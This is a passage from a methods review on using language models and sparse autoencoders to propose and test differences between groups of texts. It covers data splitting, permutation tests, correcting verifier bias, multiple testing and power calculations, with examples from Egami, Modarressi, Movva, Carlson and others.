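There are six ways to treat two of the four people. If Persons 1 and 2 get the treatment, the answers cover only candidate morals and immigration, so a codebook based on them has only those two categories. If Persons 3 and 4 get it, the categories are polarisation and taxes. The other four assignments produce all four topics.

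Suppose the researchers want to estimate the treatment's effect on whether people write about candidate morals. The treatment makes two of the four people, Persons 1 and 2, write about it, so the true effect is 0.5. With a codebook fixed in advance, the estimate is 1 when Persons 1 and 2 are treated, 0 when Persons 3 and 4 are treated, and 0.5 under the other four assignments. These six estimates average 0.5, the true effect. With a codebook written from the same answers, the category is missing when Persons 3 and 4 are treated, so the estimate of 0 is lost and the remaining five estimates average 0.6.

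Egami and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that bias has no meaning if each possible assignment leads to a different set of categories, because bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over all assignments. Trials normally assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else was treated. A codebook can break this assumption even if the participants never meet, because the same text may get a different code under another assignment. Egami and colleagues call this an "analyst-induced" violation in their 2018 preprint.

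Splitting the data solves the problem because changing who is treated in the test set can no longer change the categories. The codebook still depends on who was treated in the training set, but Egami and colleagues compare this to writing a codebook after a pilot study.

Cross-validation would waste less data, because the two halves swap roles and every document is used for testing once. But Egami and colleagues explain that each round could produce different categories, with no coherent way to match them. A person who has read one half also can't forget it before reading the other. A language model can start afresh on each half, but its categories could still differ between rounds.

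Researchers who follow the rule against changing the codebook may have to repeat an experiment. In one experiment by Egami and colleagues, 1,299 people read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. The treatment group also read that he had a previous conviction for a violent crime and a previous deportation. Everyone then wrote what the government should do with him. Egami and colleagues found topics in half of the answers and labelled them using three categories: prison, deport and allow to stay. When they applied the topics to the other half, they saw that some of the labels were wrong. Correcting them then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 people. This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before using the test half.

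### Predicting who was treated

In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) apply this kind of split when a language model proposes the descriptions. They first ask whether the treatment changed the texts, then what changed, and finally how much of the difference their description covers.

To answer the first question, the researchers test whether a model can tell from a text whether its author was treated. They give the model a single prompt containing all the training documents with their group labels, followed by all the held-out documents without labels. The model predicts the label of each held-out document. The researchers calculate Δ, the improvement in accuracy over a trivial rule, such as always guessing the larger group.

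To find out whether Δ could be due to chance, they use a *permutation test*. They shuffle the true labels among the held-out documents B times, keep the predictions as they are, and calculate the improvement Δ_b for each shuffle. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}(\Delta \le \Delta_b)}{1 + B}$$

The sum counts the shuffles that do at least as well as the true labels. Adding 1 to the top and bottom includes the true labels as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be 0. With three treated and three untreated documents, there are 20 ways to arrange the labels, and only one matches a given set of predictions perfectly. A model that gets all six right therefore has a p-value of about 1/20, or 0.05.

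Let Y_i be the text of document i, W_i its true label and Ŵ_i the predicted label, and let T and H be the training and held-out sets. Proposition 1 of the paper requires that

$$(\hat W_i)_{i \in H} \;\perp\; (W_i)_{i \in H} \;\mid\; (Y_i, W_i)_{i \in T},\; (Y_i)_{i \in H}$$

The condition is that the predictions add no information about the held-out labels beyond what the training documents, their labels and the held-out texts already provide. If this condition holds and the treatment has no effect on the texts, the probability of a p-value at or below α is at most α.

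The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works. If the treatment has no effect, the held-out labels are unrelated to the texts, so every arrangement of the labels is equally likely. The predictions were made without these labels, so they stay the same under every arrangement. The true Δ is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 1 + B values, and the chance that it falls in the top 5% is at most 5% for any number of documents. A poor model makes the test less likely to detect a real effect but doesn't produce more false positives.

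The shuffling must match how the researchers assigned the treatment. If they randomised whole villages, all the documents from a village share a label, so the test should shuffle the labels of villages. Shuffling individual documents would overstate the evidence, as would treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent. Modarressi and colleagues note that their results extend easily to trials that randomise clusters.

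### Held-out texts in the prompt, held-out labels in the training data

The condition allows the model to read the held-out texts while it makes its predictions. For example, it may find two clusters of texts and guess that one is the treatment group. If the treatment has no effect on the texts, the clusters are unrelated to which texts come from the treatment group, and the guess is no better than chance.

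The labels must stay hidden, and indirect clues must not reveal them. If the analyst lists the treated documents first or numbers them by group, a document's position or number reveals its label. Modarressi and colleagues use random document numbers and tell the model that these carry no information about the group.

A model may also have been trained on the labels. If a trial's data are online, with each participant's answer next to their treatment label, a model that memorised the file in training could predict every label even if the treatment did nothing. The permutation test would then give a very small p-value.

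In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) found that GPT-4o had memorised some text from public datasets. They gave it the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 exactly. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of each bill, it still completed 330 exactly. For 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number from 60 to 73. Having seen a text can also help a model that can't reproduce it, so these counts probably understate the problem.

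Ludwig and colleagues suggest using a model with published weights and testing it on documents written after its release, or using documents that were never public. They also show that a random sample from a known corpus gives a fair estimate of how well a model predicts across that corpus. However, random sampling would not make the permutation test valid, because if the model has memorised the labels of the whole trial, it has also memorised those of any random sample from it.

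### Why the proposer must not read the held-out texts

Modarressi and colleagues start a new conversation with the model to find out what changed, giving it only the training documents and their labels. The model proposes up to six themes as hypotheses, each with a scale for how strongly it applies, such as 0 to 3 for how much a text emphasises causal effects. A person scores the held-out texts on each theme before the labels are available. The estimated effect is the treatment group's average score minus the control group's.

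Proposition 2 shows that this estimate is unbiased and gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the themes, written f̂, satisfy

$$\hat f \;\perp\; (Y_i, W_i)_{i \in H} \;\mid\; (Y_i, W_i)_{i \in T}$$

This condition is stricter than the one in Proposition 1, because the themes must be independent of the held-out texts as well as their labels. Suppose a job-training programme makes people write much more about work, so a model can predict most labels from the texts. Suppose also that, by chance, the held-out texts of treated people mention the weather more often. A proposer that reads these texts can predict who was treated, find the accidental difference and propose "mentions the weather". The true labels will then confirm this theme, because most of the predictions were right. The prediction test avoids this problem because its guarantee concerns the case where the treatment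 has no effect, and predictions of the labels from the texts are then no better than chance.

Analysts may drop, reword or add themes before the test, as long as they have not seen any held-out data. This lets them remove differences that are real but uninteresting. In a job-training trial, for instance, treated people may write that they attended the programme, which describes the treatment rather than its effect. Such sentences also reveal which group the writer was in, so an analyst could mask them before scoring.

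### A real difference with a false description

Fresh data and hidden labels do not correct a verifier that misapplies a theme, like the one that counted snack boxes as mentions of family. Modarressi and colleagues call this problem *theme score bias*, and give the example of a language model that counts any text with a vehicle in it as being about cars, even if the vehicle is a boat. Suppose 10% of each group write about cars, while another 30% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group write about boats. The model then counts 40% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group as writing about cars. The difference of 0.20 is real, but it comes entirely from texts about boats.

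High overall accuracy does not rule this out. A verifier that is wrong about only 5% of texts can create a difference of 0.10 between two groups of equal size if all its errors are false positives in one group.

Ludwig and colleagues show how much such errors can matter. They had five language models, each with nine prompts, label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company, and then related the labels to stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction.

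For this reason, Modarressi and colleagues leave the final scoring to people. They assume an expert can score each theme correctly. This is reasonable for cars and boats but less certain for a theme such as "methodological focus", on which two people might reasonably disagree. A second scorer would show how often they do.

### A test on 200 abstracts

Modarressi and colleagues tried the method on abstracts of econometrics papers instead of a real trial. One of the researchers sorted 200 randomly chosen abstracts into those that matched the researcher's own interests (group A) and those that didn't (group B). The language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had probably been trained on many of the abstracts, but its training data could not have included these labels or shown which abstracts would be in the held-out half. Training on the abstracts is therefore unlikely to have affected the themes.

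Half of the abstracts were used for training and half for testing. Gemini assigned 86 of the 100 held-out abstracts to the correct group, while always guessing group B would have given 71 correct. None of 10,000 shuffles gave a result as good as Gemini's, so the p-value is about 0.0001 by the formula above.

Gemini then proposed five themes, and a different member of the team scored the held-out abstracts on each theme from 0 to 3. Gemini scored the same abstracts for comparison. The table shows group A's average score minus group B's. The standard errors combine those the paper reports for each group.

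| Theme | More common in, according to the proposer | Person's scores (standard error) | Gemini's scores (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects and identification | A | 1.21 (0.23) | 1.53 (0.25) |
| New econometric methods | A | 0.38 (0.16) | 0.66 (0.13) |
| Microeconomic context | A | −0.34 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.22) |
| Financial markets and time series | B | −0.39 (0.18) | −0.72 (0.22) |
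| Networks and auctions | B | −0.04 (0.17) | −0.10 (0.19) |

Modarressi and colleagues describe the first four differences in the person's scores as statistically significant, but the difference for microeconomic context is only 1.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.09). After a Bonferroni correction for five themes, only the difference for causal effects is clearly significant.

The difference between groups on microeconomic context also has opposite signs in the two columns. Both scorers gave group A an average of 0.55, but the person gave group B 0.89 and Gemini gave it 0.38. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the direction is uncertain. Both scorers read the same abstracts, so the choice of abstracts can't explain their disagreement.

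For all five themes, Gemini's scores lie further than the person's in the direction the proposer described. This may be because Gemini scored the held-out abstracts in the same conversation in which it had read the labelled training abstracts and described the two groups. The held-out labels were hidden, but Gemini could often guess them (it was 86% accurate in the prediction test), so it may have given an abstract that looked like group A the scores it expected for group A. Gemini may also use more of the scale than the person does, although that would not explain the change of sign. Scoring the abstracts again in a new conversation, with only the themes and the texts, would help to separate these explanations.

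### How complete the themes are

A list of themes can be accurate and still miss most of what distinguishes the groups. Modarressi and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier to predict the group from the theme scores alone, and compare it with the trivial rule and with the model that reads the full texts. When accuracy is the measure of success, their *completeness* is

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from themes} - \text{accuracy of trivial rule}}{\text{accuracy from full texts} - \text{accuracy of trivial rule}}$$

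Completeness is 0 if the themes predict no better than the trivial rule, and 1 if they predict as well as the full texts do.

| Prediction based on | Held-out accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rule (always group B) | 71% | 0% |
| Themes, scored by a person | 85% | 93% |
| Themes, scored by Gemini | 81% | 67% |
| Five topics from a supervised topic model | 73% | 13% |
| Full texts, read by Gemini | 86% | 100% |

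The topic model, an older method that groups words that tend to occur together, did much worse than the themes on this small sample. The other comparisons are less certain. With 100 held-out abstracts, each percentage point of accuracy is one abstract, and 0% and 100% completeness are only 15 abstracts apart. Three more mistakes would have lowered completeness from 93% to 73%.

Completeness also measures only how well the themes predict the group, not what share of the effects they describe. In the job-training trial, the theme "mentions attending the programme" might identify nearly every treated person. Its completeness would then be close to 100%, even though it describes none of the programme's effects. And if the model that reads the full texts misses a difference, the themes can miss it too without lowering completeness.

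### Correcting the verifier with a few human scores

Having a person score every held-out text may cost too much. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a language model score all of them, while a person scores a random subset from each group. If d_model and d_person are the differences between the groups according to each scorer, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat d = d_{\text{model}}(\text{all}) - \left[\, d_{\text{model}}(\text{subset}) - d_{\text{person}}(\text{subset}) \,\right]$$

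The part in brackets estimates the verifier's bias. In the example with cars and boats, the model's scores might give a difference of 0.20 across all the held-out texts. In the subset, the model's scores might give 0.22 and the person's 0.03. The estimated bias is then 0.19, and the corrected difference is 0.01. The correction can be large in practice, since the model's scores in D5 were on average more than twice the human ones.

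The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the verifier is, but its precision depends on how closely the verifier agrees with the person. Suppose there are h held-out texts in a group and the person scores ℓ of them. That group then contributes the following to the variance of the estimate:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{person})}{h} + \left(\frac{1}{\ell} - \frac{1}{h}\right)\operatorname{Var}(\text{model} - \text{person})$$

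The person's scores alone would contribute Var(person)/ℓ. Adding the model's scores therefore helps only if the model's errors vary less than the person's scores. For a yes-or-no property that 30% of texts have, the person's scores have a variance of 0.21. If the model disagrees with the person on 10% of texts, equally often in each direction, its errors have a variance of 0.10. With 500 texts per group, 50 of them scored by the person, the combined estimate is as precise as about 95 human scores per group.

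Ludwig and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the bills from Congress, for which trained annotators had already recorded the policy topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250. Across 1,000 simulations for each combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, the uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to the truth on average. The corrected estimates also always had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The correction also helps prevent analysts from trying many prompts and picking the one that gives the result they want, because every prompt then leads to an estimate of the same quantity.

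### Archiving the themes before opening the data

Researchers often guard against such choices by publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data. Modarressi and colleagues consider this insufficient and impractical for language models. The same prompt can give different themes on a second run, even at the lowest randomness setting, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. A strict plan would also stop researchers from improving a prompt or removing a useless theme.

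They propose to archive the model's output instead of fixing the whole procedure in advance. A third party keeps the held-out data while the analyst works freely on the training data. The third party releases the held-out data and certifies the result only after the analyst has committed to a final list of themes. The themes don't need to be reproducible, because the test applies to the archived list, however the analyst arrived at it.

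The prediction test complicates this, because the model needs the held-out texts to predict their labels. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that the third party could release the texts first and the labels only after the analyst has registered the predictions. If the same trial also tests themes, the analyst should register the themes before receiving the held-out texts, because Proposition 2 requires the themes to be independent of those texts. It is then safest for the analyst to register both the predicted labels and the blind theme scores before the third party releases the true labels. An analyst who thinks of a better theme after that needs new participants to test it.

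## Concepts from sparse autoencoders: splitting the data or testing every concept

A proposer that works from a prompt reads only a small part of a large dataset. A sparse autoencoder can supply a long list of candidate properties before anyone compares the two datasets. The analyst can then use one part of the data to choose a few properties and another part to test them, or test the whole list on all the data.

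### Turning a text into a few active features

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. For an embedding e, the features z and the rebuilt embedding ê are

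$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right)\right), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make ê as close to e as possible. For restaurant reviews, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,024 features, of which at most 32 can be active in one review. Because so few can be active in each text, many features each come to represent a single idea. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists examples such as "Climate change or global warming" from news headlines and "A person named Katie or Kathryn" from speeches in the US Congress. The network learns these features from the texts, without group labels.

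### Testing the names on new texts

Movva and colleagues' system, HypotheSAEs, looks for features that predict a label, such as a speaker's party. It fits a regression to the training texts with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and adjusts the penalty until 20 features remain. GPT-4o then reads ten texts in which a feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and names the property that separates them. It does this three times, and the system keeps the name that best matches the feature on 200 texts. Finally, the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each name applies to each held-out text.

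Movva and colleagues split the data into three parts. They train the autoencoder and select features on the training part. They use the validation part to choose how many features the network has and how many can be active at once. The held-out part is the verification set, and there is no separate final test set.

The table shows the number of texts in each part (pairs of texts for headlines) and how many of each system's 20 hypotheses were significant on the held-out part.

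| Dataset and label | Training / validation / held-out | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: which of two got more clicks | 8,800 / 1,000 / 4,400 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Yelp reviews: star rating | 200,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Congress speeches: party | 114,000 / 16,000 / 12,000 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total, out of 60 | | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |

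BERTopic sorts texts into clusters and names the clusters. NLParam trains a network on the labels and has a language model name the network's units, while HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples. NLParam and HypoGeniC were too expensive to run on more than 20,000 training texts, so they had less data for Yelp and Congress. The smaller training sets can't fully explain their results, because they had all the headlines and did worst there.

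With 20 hypotheses per dataset, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025. If all 60 hypotheses were false, about 0.15 would pass on average, so chance explains almost none of the 45 that passed.

However, Movva and colleagues test significance by putting all 20 hypotheses into one regression and checking whether each adds something to the other 19. A real difference can fail this test because another hypothesis already covers it, and a hypothesis can pass even when the two groups barely differ on it. For example, "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant for Congress, although speeches with and without it were almost equally likely to come from Republicans.

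Their measure of size also differs from the difference score. The *separation score* S is the average label of texts with the property minus the average label of texts without it. If r is the share of all texts with the property and q the share of texts in dataset A, then S is related to the difference score d by

$$S\,r(1-r) = d\,q(1-q)$$

A rare property can strongly indicate a speaker's party when it appears and still account for little of the difference between the parties. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" has a seemingly large S of 0.30, but its AUC is 0.53, so d is only about 0.06. The formula then implies that roughly 5% of speeches contain the phrase.

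Movva and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why the names need a test of their own. Let Z indicate that a feature is active and Ẑ that its name applies. For labels between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\,\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\,\Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Precision and recall measure how often the feature is active when the name applies, and how often the name applies when the feature is active. If both are high enough, the name also predicts the label. In practice, the guarantee is weak. When GPT-4o wrote ten names for each of 20 Yelp features, the best name for each feature had a median F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.79. If that held across all texts, δ would be at least 0.21, and for a feature with a separation of 0.30, the name's guaranteed separation would be at most 0.09.

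In the same experiment, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in held-out ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, GPT-4o wrote both "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and a vaguer name about the restaurant responding to a complaint. Of the two, only the billing name predicted ratings on new reviews.

### Repeated headlines and repeated speakers

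The same headline can appear in several click experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline was in both the training and held-out parts. They divided long speeches into ten-sentence passages, kept all the passages of a speech in the same part, and used only one passage per speech in the held-out part.

Peng and colleagues do not describe keeping all of a speaker's speeches on the same side of the split. This matters because the party label comes from the speaker. Their list of features from Congress includes "North Dakota or its communities". All three of North Dakota's members in that Congress were Democrats, so mentions of the state would predict party in held-out speeches too, but we would learn nothing from them about Democrats from other states. The 12,000 held-out passages come from only about 535 members, or about 22 each. If the correlation between two passages by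 the same member is 0.1, the 12,000 passages carry as much information as about 3,800 independent ones.

### Holding topic or time constant

Even a split by speaker would leave differences that are real but irrelevant. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of national parks, which are not a partisan issue. Mentions of parks still predict party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, and the same pattern would appear in new speeches.

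Xu and colleagues therefore change how HypotheSAEs selects features. The researcher names a factor to hold constant, such as policy area. One method subtracts each policy area's average from the features and the labels, and gives rare areas more weight. Another lets a feature's relationship with the label differ between groups, which is necessary if that relationship reverses, for instance between two periods.

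The experiment testing these methods used collections of congressional bills with known differences, each split 60:20:20. A collection of 2,400 bills gives 1,440 for training, 480 for validation and 480 for testing. The training bills are used to fit the autoencoder and select the features, and the validation bills are used to choose among nine network settings. A language model then judges which test bills fit each hypothesis. The whole experiment was run with ten random seeds, each with a new draw of topics, so the results don't depend on one lucky split or easy set of topics.

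When the relevant topics were rare, the reweighting method reached an F1 score of 0.53 against the known answers, compared with 0.23 for ordinary selection. When the direction reversed between periods, the other method scored 0.58, compared with 0.36. The p-value for the second comparison is 0.002 (2/1,024), the lowest possible with ten seeds, so the other method scored higher in all ten.

Xu and colleagues chose the network settings based on how closely the hypotheses matched the known answers in meaning. The validation and test bills have the same answers, so the reported scores for similarity of meaning are probably a little high despite the split. The comparison among the autoencoder methods is fairer because they all used the chosen network.

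They also applied the method to about 10,000 segments of mathematics lessons, again split 60:20:20, to find what distinguishes teachers who deal well with students' errors. Each segment lasts about seven and a half minutes, so one lesson supplies several, and they don't specify whether they kept all of a lesson's segments in the same part of the split. One hypothesis, "contains extended classroom discussions about units of weight", could come from a few lessons whose segments were divided between the parts.

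### The case for testing the whole list

In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses an autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on a large outside collection of text. Carlson records which of its features, or "concepts", are active in each new text, and tests every concept that appears at least once.

Carlson uses 10% to 20% of the user's texts only to check the names of the concepts, and runs all the tests on the rest. None of the data serves as a proposal set.

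Testing every concept doesn't require a separate proposal set. A proposal set keeps the search for hypotheses separate from the data used to test them, and here the list of concepts was fixed before the data existed. If a treatment has no effect on a concept, the p-value for that concept is as trustworthy as if it were the only one tested. The number of tests is also known, so an analyst who tests 5,420 concepts can correct for 5,420 tests. Leaving out concepts that never appear is harmless, since they cannot differ between the groups.

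The list also avoids the problem that Egami and colleagues found with codebooks. Its categories cannot depend on who received the treatment, because the autoencoder was trained on texts from outside the trial. With an autoencoder trained on the trial's own texts, without labels, a test of every feature would still be valid if the treatment had no effect at all. But if the treatment did change the texts, the features would depend on who was treated.

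A fixed list of concepts may also include differences that nobody would think to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used sparse autoencoder features to compare language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained corrupted characters 35 percentage points more often than a Qwen3 model's.

The obvious worry is that correcting for thousands of tests leaves nothing significant. Carlson reanalysed several published experiments, and the results vary widely:

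| Experiment | Texts tested | Concepts | Discoveries, any false one unlikely | Discoveries, five or more false ones unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Seeing a tweet that cites an article read beforehand | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

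"Unlikely" here means a probability of at most 5%. Carlson sets the thresholds by resampling, which accounts for concepts that tend to occur together. In the experiment with the expert's explanation, a plain Bonferroni correction would have given 97 discoveries instead of 106.

Accepting a few false discoveries makes a larger difference. If the 5,420 tests were independent, allowing up to four false discoveries would raise the p-value threshold from about 0.000009 to 0.00036. Some of the 162 discoveries overlap, because several concepts can cover the same idea. In the email experiment, three concepts responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

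### A valid test with an uncertain name

The tests identify concepts only by number, so Claude Sonnet writes a short description of a concept after reading the ten texts in which it is most active, with the relevant words marked. Carlson's prompt does not mention the groups, so the model isn't searching for a difference between them. But the description is still based on a few extreme examples from the same texts that produced the discovery. A concept that is most active on "consumer spending" may also be weakly active on many texts about something else.

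Another language model applies the description to each held-out text, and Carlson measures how often the model's answer agrees with the concept's activity. Descriptions with more than 75% agreement count as "well-interpreted".

A description can easily reach 75% agreement with a rare concept. If a concept is active in 10% of texts, a description that never applies agrees with it 90% of the time. Even for a common concept, 75% agreement allows an error of up to 0.50 in the difference in frequency between two groups of equal size. Carlson also defines precision and recall for descriptions, which would expose a description that never applies, but the published results use only agreement.

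Carlson's held-out texts show how well a name fits a concept, but not whether texts that fit the name are more common in one group. HypotheSAEs tests this directly, because its verifier applies each name to new texts from both groups. An analyst using Carlson's method could also test it by comparing the language model's answers between the groups on the held-out texts, but in a small experiment, the 15% of texts held out would be too few for a precise result.

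Sparse autoencoders may also be less useful for measuring concepts than for finding them. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations in which simpler methods detected known concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, but they argue that autoencoders are still good at discovering concepts that nobody had specified. HypotheSAEs uses them for discovery, then measures the concepts with a language model that reads the text. Carlson's method uses the same features both to suggest differences and to measure them.

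### Differences that are not on the list

A fixed list can reveal only differences that match a concept on it. Movva and colleagues give a rough idea of how much information an autoencoder can lose. For headlines, predictions from all its features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings. A larger network did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines. For the Congress speeches, the full set of features lost nothing. Carlson's network is different and much larger, so it could lose more or less.

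One of Carlson's results could be a gap of this kind. In the inflation experiment, the expert's explanation attributed rising prices to pent-up demand after the pandemic. The original researchers coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points and mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9 points. Carlson's method found the rise in pent-up demand mentions but no fall in any concept about energy. It did find fewer references to the war in Ukraine and to other countries, and Carlson suggests that people's attention had shifted from global to domestic causes.

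The list may lack a suitable energy concept, but the sample may also have been too small. If the 758 people were divided equally and 10% of them mentioned energy, a difference would have to be about 9.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, even with the more lenient threshold. The test could therefore easily miss a fall of 7.9 points.

### Twenty hypotheses on half the data, or 5,000 concepts on all of it

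The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how small a difference each can detect. Suppose there are 1,000 texts in each dataset and about 30% of them have the property in question. With m tests, n texts tested in each dataset and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest true difference with an 80% chance of detection is about

$$d_{min} = \left(z_m + 0.84\right)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

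Here z_m is the number of standard errors a result needs to pass, which is 3.02 for 20 tests and 4.42 for 5,000.

| Design | Texts tested per dataset | p-value needed | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hypotheses, half the data | 500 | 0.0025 | 0.112 |
| 5,000 concepts, all the data | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.108 |
| 5,000 concepts, 85% of the data | 850 | 0.00001 | 0.117 |
| 20 hypotheses, 80% of the data | 800 | 0.0025 | 0.089 |
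| 5,000 concepts, all the data, up to four false discoveries | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.090 |

The first two designs are almost equal. The number of standard errors required grows very slowly with the number of tests, so going from 20 tests to 5,000 is about as harmful as giving up half the data. The two designs would break even if the list had about 13,000 concepts.

Small changes in the design matter more than the choice between the fixed list and the half split. Reserving 15% of the texts to check names, as Carlson does in two of these experiments, makes the fixed list slightly worse than the half split. A proposer that needs only 20% of the data does better than either design. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it assumes independent tests and has a weaker guarantee.

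The calculation also overstates the power of both approaches. For the half split, it assumes that the proposer has written down the right hypothesis. If the proposer does so 60% of the time, the chance of finding a difference of 0.112 falls from 80% to 48%. For the fixed list, it assumes that the list contains the right concept and that this concept measures the property perfectly. A concept active in 70% of the texts with the property and 5% of those without it shrinks every difference to 65% of its true size, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.108 to 0.166.

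The choice between splitting the data and testing every concept matters little for a large dataset. With 5,000 held-out texts in each group, a test of 20 hypotheses can detect a difference of about 0.035, so the analyst may as well split the data and test the hypotheses as worded. The fixed list of concepts is most useful for experiments with a few hundred participants, where every text is valuable.

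### Swapping the halves

An analyst who splits the data in half can also use each half for both steps, proposing hypotheses on the first half and testing them on the second, then doing the reverse. This produces 40 hypotheses, each tested on texts that weren't used to propose it. The Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.00125, and the smallest detectable difference rises only from 0.112 to 0.118. The proposer also has two chances to identify each difference. If it has a 60% chance in each round and the rounds are independent, the chance of finding a difference of 0.112 rises from 48% to about 69%.

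The difficulty is matching the two sets of results, as Egami and colleagues point out for codebooks. One round may produce "mentions family" and the other "talks about children or parents". Carlson advises against swapping when the results are descriptions, because a model is unlikely to write the same description from two small samples.

Keeping only the hypotheses that appear in both rounds also makes both of their scores too high, so their average is too high as well. The proposer wrote each of these hypotheses in the first round because of the first half of the data, and in the second round because of the second half, so keeping only the matches favours properties that happened to stand out in both halves. It is safer to report every hypothesis that passes the stricter threshold in its own round, or to require a matched pair to pass separately in both.

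Autoencoder features are easier to match between rounds. If the analyst trains the autoencoder once, without labels, feature 212 is the same feature in both rounds, whatever name the language model gives it. Averaging the scores of only the features selected in both rounds would still exaggerate the difference.

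## How many hypotheses survive on new data, and what repeated testing does

Few studies count how many hypotheses pass a test on the data that suggested them and then fail on new data. Liu and Yang (2026) count them in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, but their data are patient records, not text.

### Unexpected relationships in a stroke trial

Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. The models predicted a patient's outcome after six months from 25 facts recorded at the start, such as age and blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra then sent each model made-up patient records and read its predictions. In three runs per model, it listed relationships that a doctor would not expect, for example that two symptoms together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

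The training patients were in effect the proposal set, even though GPT-6 Astra never saw a patient record. The prediction models had learned from those patients, so chance patterns among them could still influence the hypotheses.

A relationship "held" if, in a regression that also included the 25 facts, it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The researchers ran this test on later patients and, as a preliminary check, on the training patients.

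| Source of the relationships | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the check on training patients | Passed the check and held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33% of 103) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30% of 82) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12% of 17) |

About two thirds of the GPT-6 Astra relationships that passed a check on the training patients failed on later patients. The check raised the share that held on later patients from 11% to 33%, but it removed half of the 68 relationships that held. That loss is probably less serious than it sounds, because the 498 relationships that failed the check held 7% of the time, hardly more often than random pairs. Chance alone would account for about 12 of the 34 removed relationships that held.

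A relationship that fails on later patients may still be real. The test set had 7,578 patients with a known outcome and the training set had 11,707, so standard errors were about 24% larger in the test set. A real effect just big enough to pass on the training patients would pass again on the later ones only about 35% of the time.

The patients may also have changed. The training patients joined the trial between January 1991 and March 1995, and the test patients between April 1995 and May 1996. If the mix of hospitals or treatments shifted, a relationship could be real in the first group and weaker in the second. All 68 relationships that held kept their direction when Liu and Yang left out any one country, but this doesn't explain why the others failed. Repeating the study with a random split would show how much of the failure comes from the change in patients.

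The regression scan searched the training data directly for the same kinds of relationship, without a language model. Its success rate was 28%, compared with 11% for the language model, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Among candidates that passed the check, the two sources did about equally well. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed the check and held, and 16 of those were also among the scan's successes, so the language model added three. Its own estimates of which relationships would hold were only a weak guide, so most of the useful selection came from the check on data.

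### An agent that reads its own p-values

GPT-6 Astra proposed its relationships without seeing the results of testing earlier ones on patient data. Other systems test a hypothesis, show the result to the model that proposed it, and ask for a better version. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such system, ExperiGen, which has two language-model agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis, such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive", and the Experimenter measures the necessary features and runs a statistical test.

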